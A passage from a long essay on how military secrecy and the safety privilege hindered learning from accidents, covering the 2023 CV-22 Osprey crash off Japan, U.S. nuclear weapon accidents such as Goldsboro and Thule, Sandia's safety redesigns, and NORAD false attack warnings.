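The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* reconstructs the flight. The first message appeared 49 minutes before the crash, and the second 23 seconds later. The third came about 12 minutes after that, when the aircraft was about 10 miles from a suitable airfield. The pilot decided to continue toward Okinawa, almost 300 nautical miles across open water, and watch for other symptoms. Two more chip burns followed, and then the serious warning. He turned toward the airport on Yakushima island, about 60 miles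 away, although there were closer places to land. Near the airport, he waited for a civilian aircraft to take off. At about 800 feet on the final approach, the left gearbox failed, and the aircraft rolled over twice and hit the sea.

The Air Current's *Flawed metal & failed communication* (2024) quotes the pilot telling his crew about a similar earlier flight with "100 and some chip burns" in about fifteen minutes, which mechanics had traced to a single sliver of metal. On the later flight, so much metal collected on the chip detector that it stopped working. When the crew got a message during the approach that the detector had failed, the pilot laughed with relief, because a broken sensor would explain the warnings. Other crews had also had harmless warnings, and pilots told Military.com, for *Pilots, Family Members Say Crew Is Being Unfairly Blamed* (2024), that chip warnings were common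 enough that crews often did not treat them as critical. Dillon and Tinsley found the same effect in their experiments, where people who knew of earlier near-misses took more risk.

Brigadier General Michael Conley, who led the accident investigation, named the gearbox failure and the pilot's decisions as the two causes. He also listed contributing factors, including poor teamwork in the cockpit and the Osprey program's inadequate risk management. He wrote that the program had "inadequately communicated" safety assessments of the gearbox to the services.

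### Who had seen the warnings

The Osprey Joint Program Office is responsible for the aircraft's safety in the Marine Corps, the Navy and the Air Force. It is part of Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which buys and supports naval aircraft. According to The Air Current, NAVAIR and the manufacturer, Bell Boeing, had known since 2011 about inclusions, tiny impurities that weaken the steel in the gears. The first in-flight gear failure that engineers attributed to an inclusion happened in 2013. Nine more in-flight failures of parts made from this steel followed over the next decade. All ten failures set off chip warnings, and the aircraft landed safely each time.

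The Associated Press' *Weak spots in metal may have led to fatal Osprey crash* reports seven earlier incidents rather than ten, apparently because it counts only one type of gear, the low-speed pinion. The gear that cracked on Gundam 22 was a high-speed pinion, a type that had never failed before, and it was too badly damaged for investigators to prove that an inclusion had started the crack. The ten failures are therefore probable but not certain precursors of the crash. Pilots could still have learned from any of them that a chip warning might mean a breaking gear.

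Bell's engineers assessed the danger in 2014, 2020 and 2022. Depending on their assumptions, they rated the loss of an aircraft or crew from an inclusion somewhere between "improbable" and "remote". In this program, "remote" meant at least one such event per million flight hours, and the fleet had flown more than 700,000 hours by August 2024. At exactly one per million, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is

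1 − e^(−0.7) ≈ 50%.

On the more pessimistic assessments, then, a fatal failure by 2024 was about as likely as not.

The true risk was probably higher than the assessments indicated. The engineers had assumed that pilots would land promptly after a chip warning, but the flight manual let pilots continue, and the pilots didn't know that the assessments relied on them to land. NAVAIR had reviewed the assessments, but they were not shared widely outside the program office.

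Reporting worked in this case. Crews landed and described the warnings, mechanics removed the gears, and engineers combined the incidents and recognized the pattern. The program office then failed to pass on what it had learned to squadrons that could have changed their procedures.

The safety privilege does not explain this. It covers statements and deliberations from safety investigations, and an engineering assessment does not become privileged merely because it concerns safety. Even if some of the information had come from privileged reports, the services could have briefed crews on it. There is no sign that anyone classified the defect either. The information seems simply to have been withheld, and The Air Current could not establish why. This could have happened without anyone deciding to conceal anything. The Osprey already had a bad reputation, so the program had an interest in not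 adding to it, as Sagan would expect. Ten safe landings may also have convinced people that chip warnings and redundant gears were working as designed.

The privilege had more effect after the crash. The Air Force briefed the families in person on the version of events in Air Force Special Operations Command's *CV-22 accident investigation report released* and gave them a copy of the public report, but the safety board's findings stayed inside the military. *Congress still waiting on Osprey crash, safety documents from Pentagon* (Copp, 2024) reported that, as of June 2024, lawmakers still had not received the details they wanted on the gearboxes. Relatives and fellow pilots objected that the crew was being blamed for underestimating a warning that the program had never properly explained. This objection seems largely right about the first few chip burns. It is weaker about the final leg,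 when the crew had orders to land as soon as possible and did not look for the nearest place to land.

After the crash, the military changed its rules so that crews must now land as soon as practical after the first chip burn and as soon as possible after the second, according to ABC News' *Japan Osprey crash caused by cracks in a gear*. The change needed no new equipment, and the services could have made it years earlier if they had seen Bell's assumptions.

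### Non-disclosure agreements for maintainers

In August 2024, the month the Air Force published its report on Gundam 22, the service's chief of safety, Major General Sean Choquette, began pushing to give aircraft maintainers regular briefings on privileged safety findings. Aircrews had received such briefings for years, but maintainers had heard about mishaps only occasionally and locally. Maintainers must sign a non-disclosure agreement to attend. News of the effort became public through an unofficial Facebook page where airmen often post photographs of accidents.

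In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps*, Air Force spokeswoman Ann Stefanek said the service was responding to an increase in maintenance-related mishaps. Nobody has to sign, she said, but those who refuse will not see the findings and will be less able to prevent accidents. One crew chief welcomed the briefings because major mishaps usually result from small errors that add up, and maintainers seldom got to see the whole sequence.

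In Military.com's *To See Crash Info, Air Force Maintainers Must Now Sign Non-Disclosure Agreements*, Dan Grazier, a former Marine captain at the Stimson Center, a think tank, accepted that classified information should stay secret. But he said the services should not hide unclassified safety information behind legal agreements, which he called "an effort to intimidate" the people they depend on. The U.S. Air Force's *PSI Cover Sheet* (2023), the cover sheet for privileged documents, warns of criminal prosecution, dismissal and civil liability for unauthorized disclosure. The moderator of the Facebook page suspected that the Air Force was simply tired of news of accidents leaking to Congress and the press.

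Both sides are partly right, because the agreements widen access inside the service but make it riskier to speak outside it. That trade is probably a good one for learning from ordinary mistakes. A mechanic who hears why another base's engine caught fire can check for the same fault that afternoon without going to the press. The trade becomes dangerous when the service already knows about a fault and does nothing. A maintainer who has read the privileged findings then knows more than before but has more to lose by telling a reporter. The Osprey's defect went unresolved for over a decade, and the public learned about the earlier failures from documents that reporters had obtained.

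The agreements might not have helped Gundam 22 either, because they give maintainers access to the findings of safety investigations, and Bell's assessments were in the program office's files.

### Does confidentiality make witnesses candid?

There is little direct evidence for the services' main claim. In *Machin*, the Inspector General told the court that witnesses would hold back without a promise of confidentiality, but he gave no figures. He credited the safety program with lowering the accident rate, though better aircraft and training could also have lowered it. Sixty years later, Stefanek made almost the same argument, that without the privilege "we don't quickly get to the root cause of a mishap", and also offered no data.

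Civil aviation provides better evidence, though it is indirect. Pilots and others have filed over two million reports with NASA, which cannot punish them, but they were volunteering information about events that might otherwise have stayed unknown. After a military crash, investigators already know that something went wrong and have the wreckage, the recordings and a list of people to question. Confidentiality may matter less in a crash investigation, or it may matter more because the consequences of blame are so much greater.

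The NTSB finds the causes of most civil crashes without promising secrecy, which complicates the services' case for the privilege. Relevant testimony to the NTSB becomes part of the public record, according to a joint-service instruction published by the U.S. Air Force (2004). The services can reply that the NTSB can compel testimony and that its witnesses do not work for it. Congress has barred the use of the NTSB's conclusions in court, so the civil system publishes its reports while protecting people from some uses of them.

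The military could test its claim that witnesses are more candid when promised confidentiality, because its safety and accident boards often question the same witnesses about the same crash, the first in confidence and the second on the record. Safety investigators can read both sets of statements, so they could count how often a witness told the safety board something important but did not tell the accident board. A service could publish the totals without naming anyone. The count would not be conclusive, since the interviews take place at different times and with different questioners, but it would be much better evidence than an affidavit.

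The evidence so far suggests that confidentiality makes some witnesses more open, particularly those whose mistakes left no trace. That justifies protecting their statements, but it is a weaker reason for withholding causes and recommendations, the part of the privilege that critics object to most. The services answer that readers could trace a finding to its source because crews and maintenance shifts are small, and that investigators will criticize commanders less freely if they expect to be quoted. The judges in *Machin* faced a similar problem when they separated the mechanics' findings from the confidential testimony. Releasing findings with the sources removed would follow the same reasoning, and the Pentagon's instruction already permits it for obscure mishaps.

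Little of the important evidence about Gundam 22 depended on a promise of confidentiality. The crew had died, and investigators worked from the cockpit recording, the broken gears and engineering files. Two of Bell's assessments had called the risk to the program "serious". Bell's engineers may have been this frank because they did not expect the public to read the assessments, as the Inspector General's argument about manufacturers would suggest. But their frankness achieved little while the assessments stayed in the program office.

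### The reviews of December 2025

On December 12, 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and NAVAIR both published reviews of the Osprey. NAVAIR had begun its review in September 2023, two months before the crash off Japan, because three earlier accidents had killed 12 people in 18 months.

GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found that the program had not fully dealt with 34 of the 79 safety risks it had assessed since 2010. Six were general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes. The other 28 had been unresolved for a median of about nine years. The program office had no regular way to send hazard and accident reports to units in the other services, and from 2020 to 2025 nobody held a joint meeting where Osprey crews could compare emergency procedures. Crews in one service could change how they flew the aircraft without crews in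 another hearing about it.

GAO also found problems that the program had excluded from its list. Osprey units had told the program office that overworked mechanics and inexperienced crews were among their main safety concerns, but the office had no authority to act on them. Moldafsky (2026) testified to Congress for GAO in *Osprey Aircraft* that the office treated these concerns as outside its scope because each service manages its own people.

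NAVAIR was just as critical of its own program office. According to The Air Current, NAVAIR's review confirmed that the gear-steel defect was one of a dozen potentially catastrophic risks that the program expected to occur at least once per million flight hours. The review found that people had often identified risks without working to eliminate them. WTOP's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025) reported that the Osprey had the second-highest number of catastrophic risks of any naval aircraft, and that these risks had gone unresolved for an average of more than ten years. In remarks published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a senior Navy official told reporters that he did not think the service had to disclose whether it had held anyone accountable.

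GAO calculated that the Marine Corps' rate of serious Osprey accidents rose from about 8.6 per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal years 2015 to 2022 to 13.9 in 2023 and 2024, and the Air Force's from about 51 to 89. But the Air Force has only 52 Ospreys, so a few accidents can change its rate sharply. Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, argues that the aircraft's long-run record is near the middle of the American military fleet, and that poor funding, weaker training and strained maintenance are raising accident rates for many types. He may be right about the comparison, and GAO's interviews support his point about maintenance and training. But his argument does not rebut GAO's finding that squadrons were not getting safety information. The Defense Department accepted that finding and all five of GAO's recommendations.

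Congress also tried to get more information from the safety boards. Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) complained that the boards' reports reach neither the public nor Congress. This is nearly true, since few members can see them, and only under restrictions. Defense One's *Pentagon will cough up summaries of three years of safety investigations* (2025) reported that a committee report accompanying the 2026 defence bill directed the Pentagon to provide, by April 1, summaries of safety investigations from January 2022 to July 2025, along with the corrective actions taken. That period includes Gundam 22. The summaries would go to the Senate Armed Services Committee, so more people would see the findings, but they would not be made public. Agencies usually follow instructions in committee reports, although these lack the force of a statute.

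Progress since then has been slow. In July 2026 GAO still listed all five of its recommendations as open. The military has ordered 73 more kits for monitoring gearbox vibration, according to Shephard's *V-22 Osprey safety upgrade moves towards wider fleet installation*. Gundam 22 had recorded unusual vibration five minutes before the first chip burn, but only ground crews could download the data, and only after a flight. Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades* reports that the Marine Corps, which has most of the Ospreys and intends to fly them until 2055, plans to have improved gearboxes in all of them by January 2033. Until then, many crews will fly with the old gearboxes and rely on the stricter landing rules.

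## Accidents with American nuclear weapons, 1961 to 2017

The Osprey's gear defect stayed inside a program office even though nobody had classified it. Secrecy about nuclear weapons is far stricter. American law restricts information about their design, and the services usually refuse to say where the weapons are. During the Cold War, the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, ran the laboratories that designed the weapons, while the armed forces stored and carried them. One laboratory, Sandia in New Mexico, was responsible for the electrical parts that arm and fire a bomb. Its engineers had to predict how those parts would behave in a crash or a fire, but the services held the records of actual crashes and fires.

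Accidents became more dangerous in the late 1950s. Crews had previously kept a bomb's nuclear core apart from its explosives until they armed it, so a crash could not set off a nuclear explosion. The new sealed-pit weapons had the core built in and were always ready for use. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, kept some bombers carrying these weapons in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole force on the ground. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that senior officials worried little about the risk. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that with proper controls the probability "approaches zero".

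### Goldsboro, January 1961

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew members died, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out. Each had an explosive yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review that describes what happened to the first bomb as it fell. A pin kept the bomb's generator from starting. The crew could pull the pin from the cockpit with a lanyard, but it came out only sideways, so an ordinary fall should have left it in place. As the aircraft broke up, the bomb bay twisted and pulled the pin out. The bomb then fell and separated from a cable, which started the generator. Pressure switches closed, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch inside it sent the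 firing signal.

The bomb's ready-safe switch kept it from exploding. The switch needed a 28-volt signal from the cockpit to turn from "safe" to "arm", and nobody had sent one.

The second bomb's parachute failed to open, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery. According to the National Security Archive, the impact turned this bomb's ready-safe switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts inside it. The bomb was therefore not close to a nuclear explosion, but the accident showed that a hard enough blow could turn the type of switch that had prevented one in the first bomb.

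The Air Force was already removing the lanyards when the bomber crashed. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had complained about them in 1959, mainly because he thought other arrangements would work better in operations. Sandia's investigators asked the Air Force to speed up the change on all bombs of this family that flew on airborne alert.

According to *Document reveals 1961 nuclear close call over North Carolina*, newspapers reported that the aircraft had been carrying nuclear weapons, but the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. Two years later, however, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told a private meeting of defence and State Department officials that an explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross".

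In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote a secret two-page memo about a popular account of the accident. He corrected some errors, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed that the country had come close to disaster. The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013) summarizes his reasoning. The bomb had four safety mechanisms. One did nothing once the bomb was in the air, and the breakup of the aircraft defeated two more. Only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" remained, and a short circuit reaching it would have been "bad news – in spades". Jones judged the mechanisms "not complex enough". The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo through a freedom of information request for his book *Command and Control*, and the *Guardian* published it in September 2013, more than 52 years after the crash.

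Experts largely agree on what happened to the first bomb but disagree about how close it came to exploding. According to an internal Sandia film that Schlosser passed to Wellerstein, some people could say that the bomb "worked exactly like designed", since a safety device prevented the explosion, while others could say that every switch but one had operated. A specialist blog takes the first view in a passage reposted in the forum thread *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961*. The blog argues that the bomb was never "one step" from detonation, because the ready-safe switch could turn only if two crew members supplied current from the aircraft at a set voltage for a set time.

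That is a fair description of how a crew would arm the bomb on purpose, but Jones was worried that stray current from torn wiring could arm it without a crew. The Sandia film also mentions about thirty incidents in which a ready-safe switch had operated inadvertently. Nobody can calculate a probability for Goldsboro from that number without knowing how many switches were in use and for how long, but the incidents show that the switch could fail.

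Both views also depend on how one counts safeguards. If four devices each fail one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, all four will fail together only once in a hundred million times. But a bomber breaking apart can defeat several devices at once. This is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind, and it makes the number of devices a poor measure of safety.

### Thule, January 1968

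On January 21, 1968, the crew of a burning B-52 bailed out over Greenland, and the aircraft crashed on sea ice near the American base at Thule. One man died. The conventional explosives in the four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

The bomber was over Thule to watch a radar station that would give early warning of a Soviet missile attack. If the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had merely failed. Sagan treats the crash as an example of a backup that created a new danger. If the bomber had hit the station, or one of its bombs had exploded there, headquarters would have lost contact with the station and the observer at the same time, which would have looked like confirmation of a Soviet attack. Officials had mistakenly seen the mission only as protection against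 false alarms, and not as a possible cause of one.

Believers in high reliability could answer that the bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion and that the government learned quickly from the 1968 crash. The United States ended airborne alert the next day, according to the fact sheet *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. But Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out that the change came seven years after Goldsboro. In January 1966, another B-52 had collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain, and contaminated the area with plutonium. Safety was also not the only reason to stop the flights, because by 1968 they had become expensive and long-range missiles had taken over some of the bombers' work.

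Officials were less open about what had happened on the ice. Denmark, which governed Greenland, publicly barred nuclear weapons from its territory, and the American government would neither confirm nor deny where it kept them. The State Department declassified most of its history of the accident, but reviewers withheld two passages about Thule. One recorded something an American official told a Danish diplomat a few days after the crash, and the other concerned the search and cleanup.

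The National Security Archive suspects that the second passage is about a uranium part, roughly the size of a marshal's baton, that searchers never found. A BBC story suggested that an entire bomb was missing, a claim the Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen later rebutted. Secrecy about the missing part probably helped the story of a missing bomb persist.

### Who could read the accident records

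In 1959 Sandia completed a study of weapon safety, apparently written by a young physicist, Carl Carlson, who had to gather accident data from military services reluctant to share it. He recommended that the Defense Department set up a channel to tell the Atomic Energy Commission about every accident and incident. As of 2014, the Archive did not know whether or when the department had done so.

The channel evidently did not work well. Drawing on Schlosser's research, Wellerstein (2014) explains in *Accidents and the bomb* that the Air Force eventually stopped telling Sandia's engineers about some of its accidents. As a result, people with full clearances worked from different facts. Air Force commanders believed the weapons were safe and dismissed civilian doubts, while the engineers who might have corrected them were missing some of the evidence. Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer,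 also concludes in *Mad Fiction*, a review of Schlosser's book, that safety engineers often could not get information they needed to make weapons less dangerous.

Secrecy rules let the services withhold information about accidents, but the services also had their own reasons for doing so. Carlson's study warned that a nuclear accident could provoke "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". The suggestion that their people made mistakes also offended some officers. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Sandia offered devices that would keep a weapon from arming until it sensed the conditions of a real launch or drop. Sandia's managers tactlessly called them "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

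An accident in South Dakota in December 1964 shows why the designers' knowledge mattered. Airmen checking a Minuteman missile's electronics repeatedly removed and replaced a fuse, which set off a small rocket. The explosion knocked the nuclear warhead loose, and it fell about 75 feet to the bottom of the silo. The Air Force asked the laboratories for help but was ready to move the warhead without it. A laboratory official persuaded the Air Force to wait for people who knew the design. They worried that static electricity could cause a detonation, so they had the warhead isolated from the crane and lifted out in a nylon net. Sandia's report recommended that the laboratories go to future accidents "whether requested or not".

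Compartmentalization continued in the 1970s. Bill Stevens ran Sandia's nuclear safety department from 1968 until he retired in 1985. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that in 1977 the Joint Chiefs completed a study of improvements to the weapons stockpile but did not give Sandia the results, even though a Sandia employee had worked on the study full time.

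The public learned much later how many accidents there had been. Schlosser obtained a document listing incidents between 1950 and 1968 that involved at least 1,200 weapons and included 32 serious accidents. The website The Black Vault, which published *Summaries of Nuclear Weapon and Material Accidents*, spent years requesting another set of official accounts before the Energy Department's nuclear security agency released them in September 2016.

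### Safer bombs

The designers' first problem was that nobody had defined "safe" clearly. In the 1960s a typical specification limited the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million, but did not say whether this was per weapon, per year or per accident. Stevens describes how Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw the difficulty. If the limit applied to each weapon, a stockpile of about 10,000 could have a total risk of

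10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 100,

which no politician would accept. In March 1968, less than two months after Thule, Walske set new limits. In normal storage and operation, the risk could be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, which lowers the figure for the stockpile to 1 in 100,000. In an accident, it could be no more than one in a million for each weapon involved. Walske had started work on these limits before the Thule crash, so that accident did not prompt them. He told the commission that he expected no increase in development time or cost.

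Sandia created its nuclear safety department under Stevens that July. He recalled telling his superiors that a small staff would find a fundamentally better approach within two years or disband. The department's early work suggested that nobody could prove a weapon met Walske's limits. So that an outside contractor could help without a security clearance, the staff analyzed the wiring of an imaginary electric stove whose switches resembled those in early nuclear weapons. The contractor could study the logic of the problem without learning anything about a bomb. A computer found far more ways for the stove to fail than anyone could check.

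Other tests showed that circuit diagrams were unreliable after a fire, because the plastic that normally insulates a circuit board can conduct electricity when it chars and connect wires that should be separate. Sandia found this flaw in a new weapon, the W72, after the factory had made about five. The laboratory had production stopped, recalled the finished units and added fuses.

The engineers could not predict every failure, so they designed bombs to fail in a predictable way. They had the basic idea by mid-1969. A barrier encloses the parts that set off the bomb and keeps out stray electricity. Current can enter only through a "strong link", a tough switch that responds to a distinctive pattern of pulses and not to a simple voltage like the one that operated the Goldsboro switch. Robert Peurifoy, another Sandia engineer, had proposed this signal in 1966. The bomb also needs a "weak link",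 a part that stops working permanently at a lower temperature than the strong link can survive, so that in a fire the bomb should become inoperable before its barrier fails.

New bombs with these features entered the stockpile from 1976, but thousands of older ones remained on alert. Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports and decided that the older bombs needed refitting. The first to object were two of Sandia's own vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath. In February 1974 they argued that a refit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, that it would take money from research, and that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway.

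Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, then briefed the Atomic Energy Commission's military director, General Ernest Graves, who did nothing. In November 1974 Fowler put the warning in writing. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing four others over the next decade. Until then, he wanted the commission to tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk and urge that the weapons be kept on alert only where national security absolutely required it.

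Officials responded by ordering studies. Meanwhile, Stan Spray, who led Sandia's safety design group, showed visitors parts that his staff had burned and crushed in tests, along with parts from real accidents. Graves and Donald Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who had become the Pentagon's senior nuclear official, were angry when they saw the parts. By 1990 about 5,000 people, including senior officers and officials, had attended what became known as the Burned Board briefings. Secrecy did not stop the engineers from sharing their findings widely among people with clearances, but most of those people could not order a refit, and those who could had budgets and deployments to protect.

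The Pentagon had a serious argument for delay. Bombers on alert were supposed to deter a surprise attack, and grounding them or removing their weapons could weaken that deterrent. Officials also asked Sandia how probable an accidental explosion was, and Sandia replied that burned electronics were too unpredictable for any such figure to mean much. According to the 1987 Sandia review, senior officials in the 1970s considered it acceptable to order more studies and improve the stockpile gradually, because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion.

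Like the shuttle's twenty-four safe missions before Challenger, the absence of a nuclear explosion in 32 serious accidents was weak evidence of safety. Even if each accident had a 9 percent chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none. The record therefore could not rule out a risk tens of thousands of times greater than Walske's one in a million. Many of the early accidents also involved bombs without their cores, which makes the evidence weaker still. Managers at Sandia and the Pentagon were treating near-misses as successes, the same mistake that Dillon and Tinsley later found at NASA.

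The dispute reached a crisis over the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that B-52s carried on ground alert. In September 1980, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons, including these missiles, caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. Eight years later, Peurifoy invited the council that oversaw nuclear weapons to a briefing and got no reply. Shortly before leaving the job, Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, wrote to the Energy Department, but he softened the letter and sent it to a lower official than his staff had suggested, and he got no reply either. When Sandia's staff tried to include the missile in an annual safety report to the president, officers in both departments resisted.

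Senator John Glenn, an outsider, got past these obstacles. He visited Sandia in April 1989 while campaigning for a colleague, and Peurifoy briefed him. When Glenn learned that the new Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, did not know about the problem, he said he would tell him. Gordon Moe, who had led a critical review of weapon safety in 1988, was soon called to brief Watkins and Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney. Moe insisted on bringing Peurifoy. Peurifoy's superiors, including Narath, who was by then Sandia's president, at first refused to approve the trip.

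In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missiles on alert despite the laboratories' concerns. Cheney took them off alert in June. In July a classified study concluded, as Sandia had, that the missile's safety was inadequate. Cheney made the order permanent in December, more than fifteen years after Fowler's letter.

Stevens attributed the result to personal commitment, perseverance and knowledge of the system, and to "serendipity plus a leak to the media". He was a participant with strong opinions, and he acknowledged that others might interpret the events differently, but the dates support him. The engineers had learned what was wrong by 1974, from classified records and from tests that no outsider could have run, but they could not get anyone to act until a senator and a newspaper became involved.

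Stevens wanted safety staff across the government to read his history, so he tried to keep it at the lowest level of restriction, but Sandia distributed it at a higher one. He then wrote a shorter version for wider circulation, and the Energy Department classified that too. The National Security Archive requested the history in 2014 and published a redacted copy in 2022.

### Minot and the damaged Minuteman

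By 2007 the weapons were safer, but people still mishandled them. In August of that year, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with cruise missiles bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Six of the missiles still had nuclear warheads, and nobody made the checks that would have revealed them. The bomber sat overnight without the required guards, flew to Louisiana and sat there for hours more before airmen at Barksdale noticed the warheads. For about a day and a half, the Air Force did not know that they were missing. The public found out within a week because officers told the *Military Times*. In 2008, after learning that the Air Force had also shipped nuclear missile parts to Taiwan by mistake, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates removed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general.

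Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel ordered a review of the whole nuclear force in 2014, partly because of Associated Press reports about its problems. During the review, three airmen damaged a Minuteman III missile in its silo near Peetz, Colorado. The missile had stopped working during a test on the night of May 16. The next morning, the leader of the maintenance team took a step that his instructions did not call for and caused $1.8 million in damage. The reviewers had not heard about the accident when they reported to Hagel on June 2, according to CBS News' *Air Force withheld nuclear "mishap" from Pentagon team*.

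A spokesman said the accident was still under investigation when the reviewers visited the missile bases. That is a poor reason for not telling them it had happened, particularly as they were experts reviewing training and equipment, though it would justify withholding conclusions about the cause. Classification does not explain the omission either, because the review was the Pentagon's own. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, wondered what other accidents the reviewers had not heard about.

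Within the missile force, the Air Force seems to have handled the mishap better. Air Force Global Strike Command said it had clarified the technical instructions, changed the training and told the other missile wings about the conditions that led to the damage. It retrained the three airmen and returned them to duty. These are appropriate responses to an honest mistake, although a spokesman said discipline was still possible.

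Outsiders cannot judge whether the changes addressed the real problem because the Air Force classified the accident report, although its policy requires it to publish such reports. After more than a year of questions, it gave the Associated Press only a short summary. According to the summary, the team leader was not proficient enough to foresee the effects of his actions, while an official statement described him as properly trained. Both could be true if the training itself was inadequate, but only the full report would show whether it was.

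### Secret inspection grades

Inspectors regularly test whether units can store, move, load and secure nuclear weapons safely. Until 2017 the Pentagon normally disclosed whether a unit had passed but kept the details secret. A revised instruction from the Joint Chiefs, which began to take effect in March 2017, classifies the grades themselves as at least Confidential, the Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported. The Air Force also told supervisors to leave certain grades out of evaluations and award nominations, according to Pons in *Nuclear Inspection grade restricted in evaluation, decoration and award comments*.

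The official reason for the change was to keep adversaries from learning about vulnerabilities, according to CBS News' *AP* report. In Inquirer News' *AP Exclusive*, Navy Captain Greg Hicks, a spokesman for the Joint Chiefs, added that a 2014 Pentagon review had advised the Air Force to adopt the Navy's stricter policy. The instruction was unclassified, but the Pentagon refused to give the Associated Press a copy. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Now Hiding Nuclear-Inspection Results* reported that Steven Aftergood, a secrecy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that the Pentagon was "acting like they have something to hide" and that what it was hiding was not national security secrets.

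The official reason for keeping grades secret has some force, because a failing grade could show an enemy which base is badly guarded. But the Pentagon could already withhold the details an enemy would need to exploit the weakness. In a 2014 case described in News Tribune's *Botched nuclear silo drill revealed*, the Air Force released a review of a failed exercise to recapture a missile silo. The Air Force admitted that the guards had not responded effectively, but removed a passage that apparently explained what they should have done.

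The Air Force can still learn despite the change, because commanders and inspectors still see the results. The change does remove outside pressure, which finally got the SRAM-A taken off alert. Units may be more candid with inspectors if a bad result no longer makes the news, but the Pentagon did not offer evidence of this.

Britain has made a similar change. For about ten years the Ministry of Defence published redacted annual reports by its internal nuclear safety regulator, which covers the country's nuclear weapons and submarines. The reports repeatedly warned of a shortage of qualified nuclear engineers. The ministry stopped publishing them after the 2014–15 report, citing national security. Campaigners objected that the earlier reports had done no evident harm. Ministers and Parliament have to fix a long-running staff shortage with money and recruitment, and the reports had let outsiders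 check each year whether they had done so.

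## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1962 to 1983

False warnings of missile attack are harder for outsiders to discover than accidents with nuclear weapons, which leave wreckage and which people nearby usually hear about. A false warning may last only seconds on a screen inside a closed command post, and outsiders learn of it only if someone there writes it down and someone else later releases the record.

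In the United States, the warnings came from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, based inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It gathered data from radars and later from satellites, and told other command posts whether missiles were coming. A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one could take much less. The system produced false alarms from the start. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon in 1960 and reported a missile attack.

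### Test data taken for an attack

When the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, American warning radars faced north, toward the Soviet Union, so the military improvised a watch on Cuba with a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey. JFKCountercoup's *The Role of the Morristown* (2012), a blog post that draws on Sagan's research, reports that the radar's crews almost misidentified an American test missile launched from Florida.

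On October 28, 1962, radar operators at Moorestown told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. They had inserted a test tape simulating such a launch just as a satellite appeared over the horizon on their radar. They rechecked their data, which seemed to confirm the attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, NORAD recognized the mistake only when the expected explosion did not happen. The public knew almost nothing about the crisis's false warnings for many years, and it is hard to establish what NORAD changed afterwards.

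Seventeen years later, NORAD was still running simulated attacks on equipment connected to its live displays. On the morning of November 9, 1979, data from one of these tests appeared as a real attack by more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon's command center saw it too. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard.

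This time, officers could check the warning against data that SAC and the Pentagon received directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no launches. In a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter that officers had noticed the discrepancy within a minute and rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the length of NORAD's assessment at eight minutes.

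A NORAD review board, similar to an aircraft accident board, investigated this alarm for four months but could not reproduce the failure. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, had meanwhile reported that an unnamed staff member had loaded the wrong tape, which the investigators never established.

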